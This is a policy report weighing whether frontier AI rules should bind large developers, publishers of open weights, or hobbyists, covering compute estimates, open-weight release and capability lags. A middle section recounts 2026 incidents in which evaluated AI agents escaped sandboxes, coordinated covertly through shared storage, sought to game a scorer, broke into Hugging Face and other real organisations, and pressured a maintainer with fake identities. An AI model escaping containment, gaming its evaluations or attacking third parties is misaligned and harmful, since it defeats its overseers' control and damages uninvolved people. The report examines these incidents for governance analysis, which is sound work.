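# Who frontier AI safety regulation should cover: large developers, or also independent researchers and hobbyists with open weights

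## How AI models are built, released and modified

Frontier AI safety regulation aims to prevent severe harm from frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Lawmakers worry about help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operator's intentions in ways the operator cannot stop. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, but some of them publish the finished model for anyone to download. A start-up, a university group or a hobbyist can then run and modify it. Lawmakers therefore have to choose whom the rules bind, and that choice depends a good deal on how models are built and shared.

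### From data to weights

An AI model of this kind is a large network of connected simple arithmetic units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, software runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the right one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After enough examples, the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and a modest amount of code can run the model without repeating the training.

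The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides development into several stages, of which pre-training and post-training matter most here. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous collection of text, images and other data through the model for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces an unrefined base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer shows the base model examples of good answers, or rewards outputs that people prefer or that a computer can verify as correct, such as code that passes its tests. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

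Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. It costs a small fraction of the original training because the weights already contain the general learning, which was the expensive part. A hospital could fine-tune a general model on radiological images, for example. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, because that tendency is stored in the weights too.

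The fraction varies a lot. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, describes its Kimi K3.1 Pro on its Kimi blog as a post-trained version of an earlier model, Kimi K3, with substantially more computing power used for post-training than before. Technically, this is further training of an existing model, as is a hobbyist's weekend project, so a law that treated all further training alike would apply the same rules to both.

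Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. It doesn't require the teacher's weights, so it works even on models that outsiders cannot download. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have produced highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art model. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it cannot directly advance the frontier, but it can help others catch up.

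Inference is the use of a trained model to produce output, such as an answer to a user's question. Each answer takes computing power, and "reasoning" models use more because they generate intermediate steps before they reply. Earlier gains in capability came mostly from bigger pre-training runs, but much of the recent improvement has come from post-training and extra computation at inference. The size of the original training run is therefore a rougher guide to capability than it used to be.

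### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training a model. Several laws use it to decide which models they cover, so it helps to see where the number comes from. The simplest estimate is a multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of training

Chips run well below their peak speed during training because they spend time waiting for memory and for each other. In *Estimation*, the research group Epoch AI says large training runs reach around 30–50% of peak speed.

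A chip with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations each second, or about 1.3 × 10^22 in a year. A training run of 10^26 operations, a common legal threshold, would take that chip roughly 7,900 years. A company with 29,000 such chips would finish in 100 days. Hobbyists therefore cannot train a model of that size at home, though they may be able to fine-tune one.

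When Epoch AI knows enough about a model's design, it prefers to calculate training compute by counting about six operations per weight for each piece of training data. Many recent models use only part of their network at a time, so the formula includes only their active weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights but activates about 104 billion of them per inference, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Counting all its weights would overstate its training compute about 27-fold.

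Epoch AI says its most confident estimates of a model's training compute may be off by a factor of three in either direction, and its speculative ones by a factor of about 31. A regulator will therefore often need the developer's own records to tell whether a model is above a compute threshold. The number of models above any fixed threshold also grows quickly. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used over 10^26 operations in training. If trends hold, around 30 notable models will be above that level by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

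### Closed, open-weight and fully open

Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, which takes in text and returns text through a hidden procedure. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) explains that this procedure may involve one or more models, as well as processing before and after. The developer can add filters, watch for misuse, close accounts or replace the model overnight. It can also restrict a version to certain customers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as its Claude Fable 5.2, but with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Mythos 5.2 as available only to organisations that pass Anthropic's verification, and to some enterprise customers through a security product.

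An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, though exact definitions differ. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* requires the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces the model can process), a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) requires only that people can download the trained weights or run them locally. A model can meet this second definition whatever its licence and whether or not its training data and training code are public.

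A fully open-source model also comes with those other parts, so another group could in principle rebuild it from scratch. Such releases are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable "open" releases and found that, as of August 2026, none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Exceptions outside that group include a national model from a Swiss public consortium, which trained it on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

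For safety rules, the weights matter most. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that someone with access to a model's weights can repurpose it, even without the data and code needed to reproduce it. Licences are a limited safeguard. Meta's licence terms prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

A developer can open a closed model later by publishing its weights. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and service, then published the weights on 5 November 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this step is irreversible, because the developer cannot call back the copies.

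### Whom a rule could bind

The developers of closed frontier models are the most obvious candidates for regulation. Within ten days in November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Google completed its Gemini 4 line, none of which can be downloaded.

Publishers are the developers that release a model's weights. The strongest are mostly Chinese: Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.AI (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). In the United States, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection both released open models for businesses in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. Europe's best-known publisher is the French company Mistral.

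Moonshot claims that Kimi K3.1 Pro matches or approaches the strongest closed models. By the company's own figures, it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. However, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that the model came first among open-weight models but only 13th overall on Agent Arena, which ranks models using real users' sessions. The model seems to be near the frontier, though behind it.

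Modifiers change a model that another developer trained, usually by fine-tuning. People have built more than 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, according to a Hugging Face figure reported in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). The finance company Ramp and the accounting firm EY are tuning Nvidia's models to handle financial documents. Others have produced thousands of modified text models specifically to disable safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). A single model may pass through several modifiers in different countries before it reaches a user, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for what it does.

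Hosts store weights for download or run open-weight models for customers. The main store is Hugging Face, with over 3 million public models. Nvidia put the platform's users at more than 18 million when it announced a $12.93 billion deal to buy it, as Exame reported in *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). Hosts that run models are easier to overlook, but many people evidently use open models without ever downloading one. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models, eight of the ten most-used models by volume in August 2026 had open weights, according to Mozilla.

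The largest open models are far too big for the memory of a consumer graphics card. At the usual precision of two bytes per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 5.6 terabytes, and compressing it to half a byte per weight still leaves 1.4 terabytes. Under the same compression, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion weights, shrinks to about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming card. But the smaller models are less capable. Mozilla put the best model that runs on a single graphics chip 23 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of benchmarks, and the best that fits on one server 10 points below. A hobbyist who wants to run or fine-tune the very largest open models will usually have to rent hardware from a company.

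### Size and openness are separate distinctions

It is tempting to picture two camps, with big companies and closed models on one side and hobbyists and open models on the other. The actual map has four corners:

| | Closed | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that train frontier-scale models | OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic with Claude Fable 5.2 | Moonshot with Kimi K3.1 Pro, Z.AI with GLM-5.3 |
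| Small actors | A start-up that fine-tunes a model and sells access only through its own website | A hobbyist who uploads a fine-tuned version of Qwen |

Some companies release both closed and open-weight models. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model in November 2026, three months after it published the weights of Qwen3.8-27B. OpenAI keeps its flagship models closed but has also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded over 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

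A rule based on size and a rule based on openness therefore cover different people. A size rule could cover Moonshot but not hobbyists. A rule on all open weights would exclude Claude Fable 5.2 and, unless lawmakers added a minimum level of capability, cover all of those 170,000 Qwen derivatives. Such a minimum matters because open-weight models differ so widely. Among the ten most-downloaded open text models in July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found some about 400 times larger than others.

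In this report, a large developer is a company that trains frontier models and exceeds a legal threshold of revenue, spending or computing power. A small actor falls below every such threshold. Whether a publisher counts as large depends on which law is used.

### Four answers

Proposals about whom to bind come down to four main positions:

- Bind large developers only, and leave everyone below the legal thresholds free of frontier safety duties.
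- Also bind anyone who publishes frontier-level weights, whatever their size, because they cannot take the weights back afterwards.
- Extend control to private computing power and to individuals, so that the authorities can see or restrict what people train, modify and run on their own machines.
- Regulate harmful use and strengthen defences instead, by punishing those who do damage with AI and protecting the likely targets, whichever model the attacker has.

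These positions can be partly combined. People who want duties for publishers normally want them for large closed developers too, and better defences are compatible with any of the other three positions. The sharpest disagreement is over small actors. They would have no new duties under a rule that covered only large developers, but could have their own hardware inspected if controls extended to private computing power.

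## Where the risk from advanced AI is concentrated

People who want to regulate only large developers usually start by arguing that dangerous capabilities would appear at those companies first. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of US firms that produce frontier AI systems at five to ten. If a future model can carry out a large cyberattack without human help, one of those firms or a Chinese rival will probably have it before any hobbyist does.

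Developers also use their models before they sell them, and some models never go on sale. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company that runs a powerful model internally to make money on financial markets. A law that applied only at release would not cover this use. They also imagine a model that departs from its developer's intentions while the developer uses it to build later models or monitor the company's cybersecurity. The fault could then spread into the systems meant to detect it.

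Some of the danger may come earlier still, in training. Much of post-training rewards a model for results that score well, so if the model gets a high score through an unintended shortcut, training strengthens the shortcut. Researchers call this reward hacking. It mattered less when models only produced text. Developers now train agents, which are models connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out long, multi-step tasks. An agent can act on real computers during training, before anyone has tested what it can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that users would have little ability to detect a dangerous tendency that came from training.

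When they wrote this in July 2025, it was mostly reasoning about what might happen. A year later there were cases.

### The incidents of 2026

The best-documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face, the main repository of open-weight models. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no intended route to the internet. The sandboxes were connected to Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and the agents escaped through it.

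According to OpenAI's August technical report, the trouble began during training in May. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open, and it attacked Artifactory to try to reach them. On 12 May another agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May agents were getting onto the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team saw some of this. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.

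After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took Artifactory offline, closed the security holes it had found and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. By the next day the agents were communicating again, this time through folder names. They found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers that process datasets, and during the attack they also copied four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the break-in a day later.

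METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, carried out *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack. The agents mostly wanted to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve. They could already produce the right answers by reverse-engineering the test, but in their written reasoning they treated this as insufficient because the scorer might check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

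This is good evidence for the concentration argument, though not all of it is independent. Most of the activity came from an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes about 5% to the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also discloses that complex cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that training then reinforced it. However, METR examined almost only the period from 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's account. The most important evidence here, that the problem began in training, therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

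The incident was also only a partial loss of control. The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions for more than a week before the company understood what was happening, but it could shut them down once it did. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", as did one of the investigators on the blog Planned Obsolescence, who added that it might be the last one.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, models broke into real systems at a total of three organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

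The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to several hundred rows of a real company's data and continued after its reasoning identified the target as real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it remained for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it found evidence that the target was real. Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model's goals differ from what its developer intended. That seems fair for the research model but is harder to accept for Opus 4.7, which had evidence that its target was real and continued in all four of its runs.

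The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found something similar in its own work on 28 July. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times across seven models, deliberately allowing internet access and switching off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

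Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The five remaining models, which AISI does not name, took none in 44 runs combined. The behaviour may be concentrated in the most capable models, but models that misbehaved as often as GPT-5.6 Sol would still have had a better than one in four chance of taking no such actions in 44 runs. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

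The Australian case came to light last, although it happened before the other break-ins at OpenAI and AISI. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got round the access controls of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quoted the deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI found no sign that the agent had opened patient records. However, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reported that the agent reached non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, and that OpenAI discovered the breach only in August. The company told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event, and the prime minister complained publicly about the delay (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks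 Australian government health portal*, 2026).

### Why incident counts are a biased sample

These cases are already influencing lawmakers. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (AP, 2026) listed mandatory incident reporting and continuous independent evaluation of frontier models among the leading proposals in the US Congress in December. Some lawmakers also want certain AI companies to keep a "kill switch" for their systems. Every known case involves a large developer's model, but this is weak evidence that large developers are where the risk is, because of how the cases came to light.

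Hugging Face detected its intruder but did not know whose it was until OpenAI came forward, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Anthropic had reached two of its three victims, and neither had noticed anything. The Australian government had also missed the Medicare breach. In each case, the explanation came from a company that had reviewed its own agents' activity. OpenAI and Anthropic published their findings on the Hugging Face break-in and the Claude evaluations, while the Australian prime minister announced the Medicare breach after OpenAI notified his government. One disclosure also prompted the next, so the cluster of cases in July and August partly reflects when people started looking.

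When someone downloads a model, fine-tunes it to stop refusing and uses it to break into a company, nobody else has a transcript, and the attacker has no reason to publish one. The victim may see the intrusion but often cannot tell which model wrote the code, or whether a model was involved at all. A list like the one above would therefore look much the same whether misuse of downloaded models is rare or far more common than accidents at developers.

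Longer lists of incidents have the same problem if they come from the same companies. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. These make it much less likely that the 2026 cases were flukes, but they don't allow a comparison with anyone else, because METR was looking at those companies.

The incidents show that such things can happen inside a developer, and a single well-documented case is enough to establish this, even if the sample is biased. Showing that developers carry more of the risk than everyone else would also require evidence about everyone else. For now, the main support for that claim is that large developers have the strongest agents and can afford to run them in enormous numbers. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym experiments, and the ones that drove the attack used exceptionally large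 amounts of computation, a scale that a hobbyist with one graphics card could not match.

But capability explains the Hugging Face break-in better than it explains Anthropic's cases. At Hugging Face, the agents found and combined several previously unknown flaws. Anthropic's models used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, which weaker models might also manage. All the agents in the evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI ran without the safeguards that the companies put on their public products. OpenAI and Anthropic say those safeguards would have caught or blocked the behaviour. This supports rules on internal use, where the safeguards may be off. It also raises a concern about open weights, because whoever runs a downloaded model decides whether it has such safeguards. A sufficiently capable open-weight agent could run under much the same conditions as the agents in these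 tests, with nobody monitoring it.

Outside testers slightly complicate the question of who counts as the developer. AISI is a government tester, and the environment in Anthropic's cases belonged to Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Neither trains frontier models, but both had access to them with safeguards off. A rule meant to cover risks inside large developers would also have to cover the people who test their models.

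### The argument from numbers

The opposing argument is that the number of actors matters as well as their power. Its usual source is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is about technology in general. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn might contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. As a thought experiment, he asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from everyday materials. Most people would never have used one, but a few among billions would have.

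Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He attributes the danger to three features of the present world: states have a limited ability to prevent individual crimes, the world has a limited ability to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a small fraction would act destructively even at great cost to themselves. He thinks nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim it is true. He also thinks protection against dangers that individuals can create would require extremely effective preventive policing, which helps explain why some people who follow this reasoning propose controls on private computing power.

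A hypothetical example shows how numbers can outweigh size. If each of n actors has the same yearly chance p of causing a catastrophe, and their chances are independent, then the chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose five large developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%. If a million people have access to a dangerous model, and each has an independent 1 in 10 million chance per year, each person is 100,000 times less likely to cause one than a developer is, but the total chance is 9.5%, nearly twice as high.

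Those inputs are made up, and the result for the million people is very sensitive to them. At 1 in 100 million per person, the total falls to 1.0%, and at 1 in a million, it rises to 63%. Nobody can measure the chance that a random person with a downloaded model will cause a catastrophe precisely enough to distinguish between those rates, so the calculation shows only that small actors might matter a great deal.

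The comparison also assumes that a small actor can cause the harm at all. If the best downloadable model cannot give an individual the means, the risk from all million people is zero, whatever their motives. If there is a 10% probability that individuals could do it, and the 1 in 10 million figure applies only if they can, their combined risk is about 0.95%, well below the developers' 4.9%. With these inputs, the million people are the bigger risk only if the probability that individuals can do it is above about 52%.

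Large developers' failures are probably not independent. These developers use similar methods and may overlook the same flaw. If they always failed together, the chance of at least one failure would be 1% instead of 4.9%. But one developer's failure can also make the others safer, as when Anthropic reviewed its records in response to OpenAI's disclosure.

For the million people, the shared factor might be a weakness in society's defences. If catastrophe were possible only in the one year out of a hundred when that weakness is open, and each person had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing it in that year, each person's average yearly risk would still be 1 in 10 million. But catastrophe would be almost certain in that one year and impossible in the other 99, so the average yearly risk from the whole group would be about 1%, not 9.5%.

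Even if the larger figure is right, the numbers argument is a better case for duties on publishers than for duties on hobbyists, at least while few people can train frontier models themselves. Nearly all of the million people in this example have the capability only because a company published the weights, so most of the risk depends on decisions by a small number of publishers. A regulator could start with those publishers, without having to guess which of the million people is dangerous.

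### Which actors can cause which harms

Whether a small actor can cause harm at all depends on the kind of harm. The sorting below is a judgement based on how each kind of harm works, and its middle rows are the least certain.

| Harm | What it takes | Who could plausibly cause it now |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A very capable agent with tools, and the computing power to keep it running | Mainly large developers and the testers they give access to |
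| Biological misuse | Expert guidance, plus materials, equipment and laboratory skill | States and well-resourced groups; individuals only if a model can make up for most of what they lack |
| Cyberattack | Anything from weak passwords to chains of unknown software flaws | Almost anyone for simple attacks; states, skilled groups and frontier agents for the hardest |
| Fraud and abusive imagery | A modest model and a willing user | Almost anyone |

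Fraud and abusive imagery are the clearest cases of harm by small actors, but they are probably the least relevant to frontier rules. They do not require a frontier model, so a threshold that covers only the most capable models will miss most of the tools involved. Ball and Ramakrishnan set these harms aside because many of them, including identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material, are already illegal. The damage is serious, but it tends to grow with the offender's effort, one victim or campaign at a time. Evidence that hobbyists make abusive images therefore does little to show that they could cause a catastrophe, though arguments for regulating open models sometimes combine the two.

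Loss-of-control risk is currently concentrated among frontier developers. The 2026 cases all involved their models, and the largest involved hundreds of agents working together. A hobbyist could also lose control of an agent, but today that agent would usually be weaker and have less computing power. There is little reason to assume that this gap is permanent. In August, OpenAI predicted that many external models, including open-source ones, would soon have capabilities comparable to those of the models in the Hugging Face attack, although OpenAI competes with those external models.

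Who can cause a cyberattack depends on the kind of attack. Criminals were breaking into companies long before language models existed, and a model that only saves them time adds to an existing problem. An agent that finds unknown flaws and combines them by itself is a much bigger change. Malicious software also spreads damage beyond its original target. Mythos 5's malicious package reached 15 systems in about an hour, including one at a security company that the agent had not specifically targeted. A small actor with a comparable model might do considerable harm without a large budget.

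Biological misuse fits Bostrom's argument best. A contagious pathogen copies itself, so one successful attack could harm many people even if the attacker has few resources. But a model can supply only part of what an attacker needs. Someone still has to obtain the materials, do the laboratory work and produce something that spreads, and mistakes that an expert would notice can ruin the attempt. If a model could guide a novice through most of this, the number of people capable of a biological attack might grow from a few expert teams to many individuals. The importance of small actors in biological attacks, and in the most serious cyberattacks, therefore depends heavily on how soon anyone can download a model capable of giving this much help.

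## How fast frontier capability reaches small actors

A small actor can get a capable model by downloading one, training one, distilling one from a stronger model or stealing one. In 2026, downloading was by far the quickest. The best downloadable models were roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test. It will probably be years before a hobbyist can train a frontier-level model from scratch.

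| Route | What it supplies | What a small actor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading published weights | A finished model | Hardware to run it, owned or rented |
| Cheaper training | A new model | Data, engineering skill and, for now, millions of dollars of computing power |
| Distillation | Some of a stronger model's abilities | A good base model, access to the stronger model and some computing power |
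| Stealing weights | A copy of a closed model | A way past the developer's security, then the same hardware as for a download |
| Stealing methods | Knowledge of what works | Data, chips and people who can use the knowledge |

Theft is the hardest route to assess, because a successful thief has good reason to keep quiet. A state or a skilled criminal group is more likely than a hobbyist to break into a frontier developer. But if the thief publishes the weights, everyone else can download them as if the developer had released them. Something similar happened in 2023, when Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers and a copy appeared on public file-sharing networks about a week later. Stolen methods spread less easily. A training recipe can save a company many failed experiments, but someone with one graphics card can do little with it.

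### The lag to the best open model

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI estimated that the lag averaged four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch AI found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, and counted the lag from that date.

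The lag estimate depends heavily on the meaning of "not significantly better." Epoch AI recalculated the index on many random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. This is a generous test, and the average lag would be six months if the open model's score had to be strictly higher.

Kimi K2.6, for example, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. That was higher than GPT-5 (150.0), released eight months earlier in August 2025, but lower than Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released five months earlier in November 2025. The uncertainty ranges for Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap heavily, so they could count as level under the more generous test.

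Epoch AI gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, so those models never enter the comparison. The figure could also be too high, because testers often run open models through outside hosts, and a badly configured host can make a model look weaker than it is.

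The lag has not shrunk steadily. Epoch AI earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, slightly shorter than the 2026 figure. Individual cases varied much more. On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, open models took over a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* OpenAI introduced reasoning models with o1-preview in September 2024, and the first really capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, followed four months later.

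In September 2026 Mozilla estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. It used data from METR, which rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted one trend to closed models and another to open ones. At the same date, the closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but a simple fit to a short series is weak support for that projection. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's, which is based on a different measure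 of capability.

When the frontier moves in large jumps, an open model can match a closed model from a few months earlier and still be far less capable than the current best one. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, compared models on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026. Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that a closed model had first reached only 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

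The gap also depends on which tests go into the score. In July, Artificial Analysis had Moonshot's Kimi K3 three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By mid-September, Kimi K3 was nine points behind the newer Fable 5.1, according to Tom's Hardware, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests, so the two gaps are not directly comparable.

### The lag on cyber tasks

General indexes mix dangerous skills with harmless ones, so the lag for a particular danger is more useful to a regulator. The best public measurements are for cyberattacks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

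The lower end comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw or reverse-engineering a program. They ranged from tasks suited to a technical novice to tasks requiring an expert with more than ten years' experience. AISI gave each model five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February.

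The upper end comes from simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack alone. One, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it had few such networks, and they lacked the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

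AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Later tests suggest that those jumps are taking longer to match. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together after its release. In one test, they measured how far models could get towards a working attack using 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading US models. CAISI had earlier judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models.

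The latest estimate of the lag is slightly longer than AISI's. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from 16 October 2026 that Z.AI's GLM-5.3, the top open model on its cyber index, scored as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. It also lists a lag of about 7 months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, so the longer lag isn't limited to cyber tasks. The lag may have grown since the summer, or the estimates may differ because Epoch AI and AISI used different tests.

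A model that is months behind the frontier can still do damage. When a developer publishes the code for a security fix, an attacker can study it to work out the flaw before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Knowing the lag therefore helps people, including defenders who want to prepare, estimate when an ability will arrive, but they still have to assess separately how dangerous it is.

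We lack comparable public measurements for biology, where small actors might matter most, as discussed in the previous section. AISI says its cyber results can't support conclusions about other capabilities. Even if the lag is six months on hacking tests, it could be shorter or longer on laboratory advice.

### Downloading a model and running it

The figures above describe the best open model, regardless of the hardware it needs. Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, which would take about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. Running it is harder. The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, call for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips, and several linked machines for a busy service. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's configuration lists 64 or more chips. Just holding the weights in memory would take about 49 top gaming cards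 with 32 gigabytes each.

A small actor can rent the hardware instead. Eight chips at an assumed $5 per chip per hour would cost $40 an hour, which a determined individual could afford for a while. Paying a host that already runs the model is cheaper still. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But a host can see the traffic and close an account, so someone who wants both a near-frontier model and complete privacy needs to control a lot of expensive hardware.

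The lag is longer for models that fit on a consumer graphics card. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that these models matched earlier frontier performance within a year. Some sources report this result as the lag for open models in general. For example, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) gives "six months to a year" for open-weight models and cites Epoch AI's work on consumer hardware.

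The consumer estimate is more than a year old, and the newer evidence is indirect. Mozilla's 23-point drop is for the best model that fits on a single chip, and a single chip can have far more memory than a gaming card. Inkling-Small, an open model from the US company Thinking Machines, fits on one Nvidia B300 but needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory, nearly six times what a top gaming card has. The best model a hobbyist can run privately at home is therefore probably further behind than that drop suggests.

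### The falling cost of training

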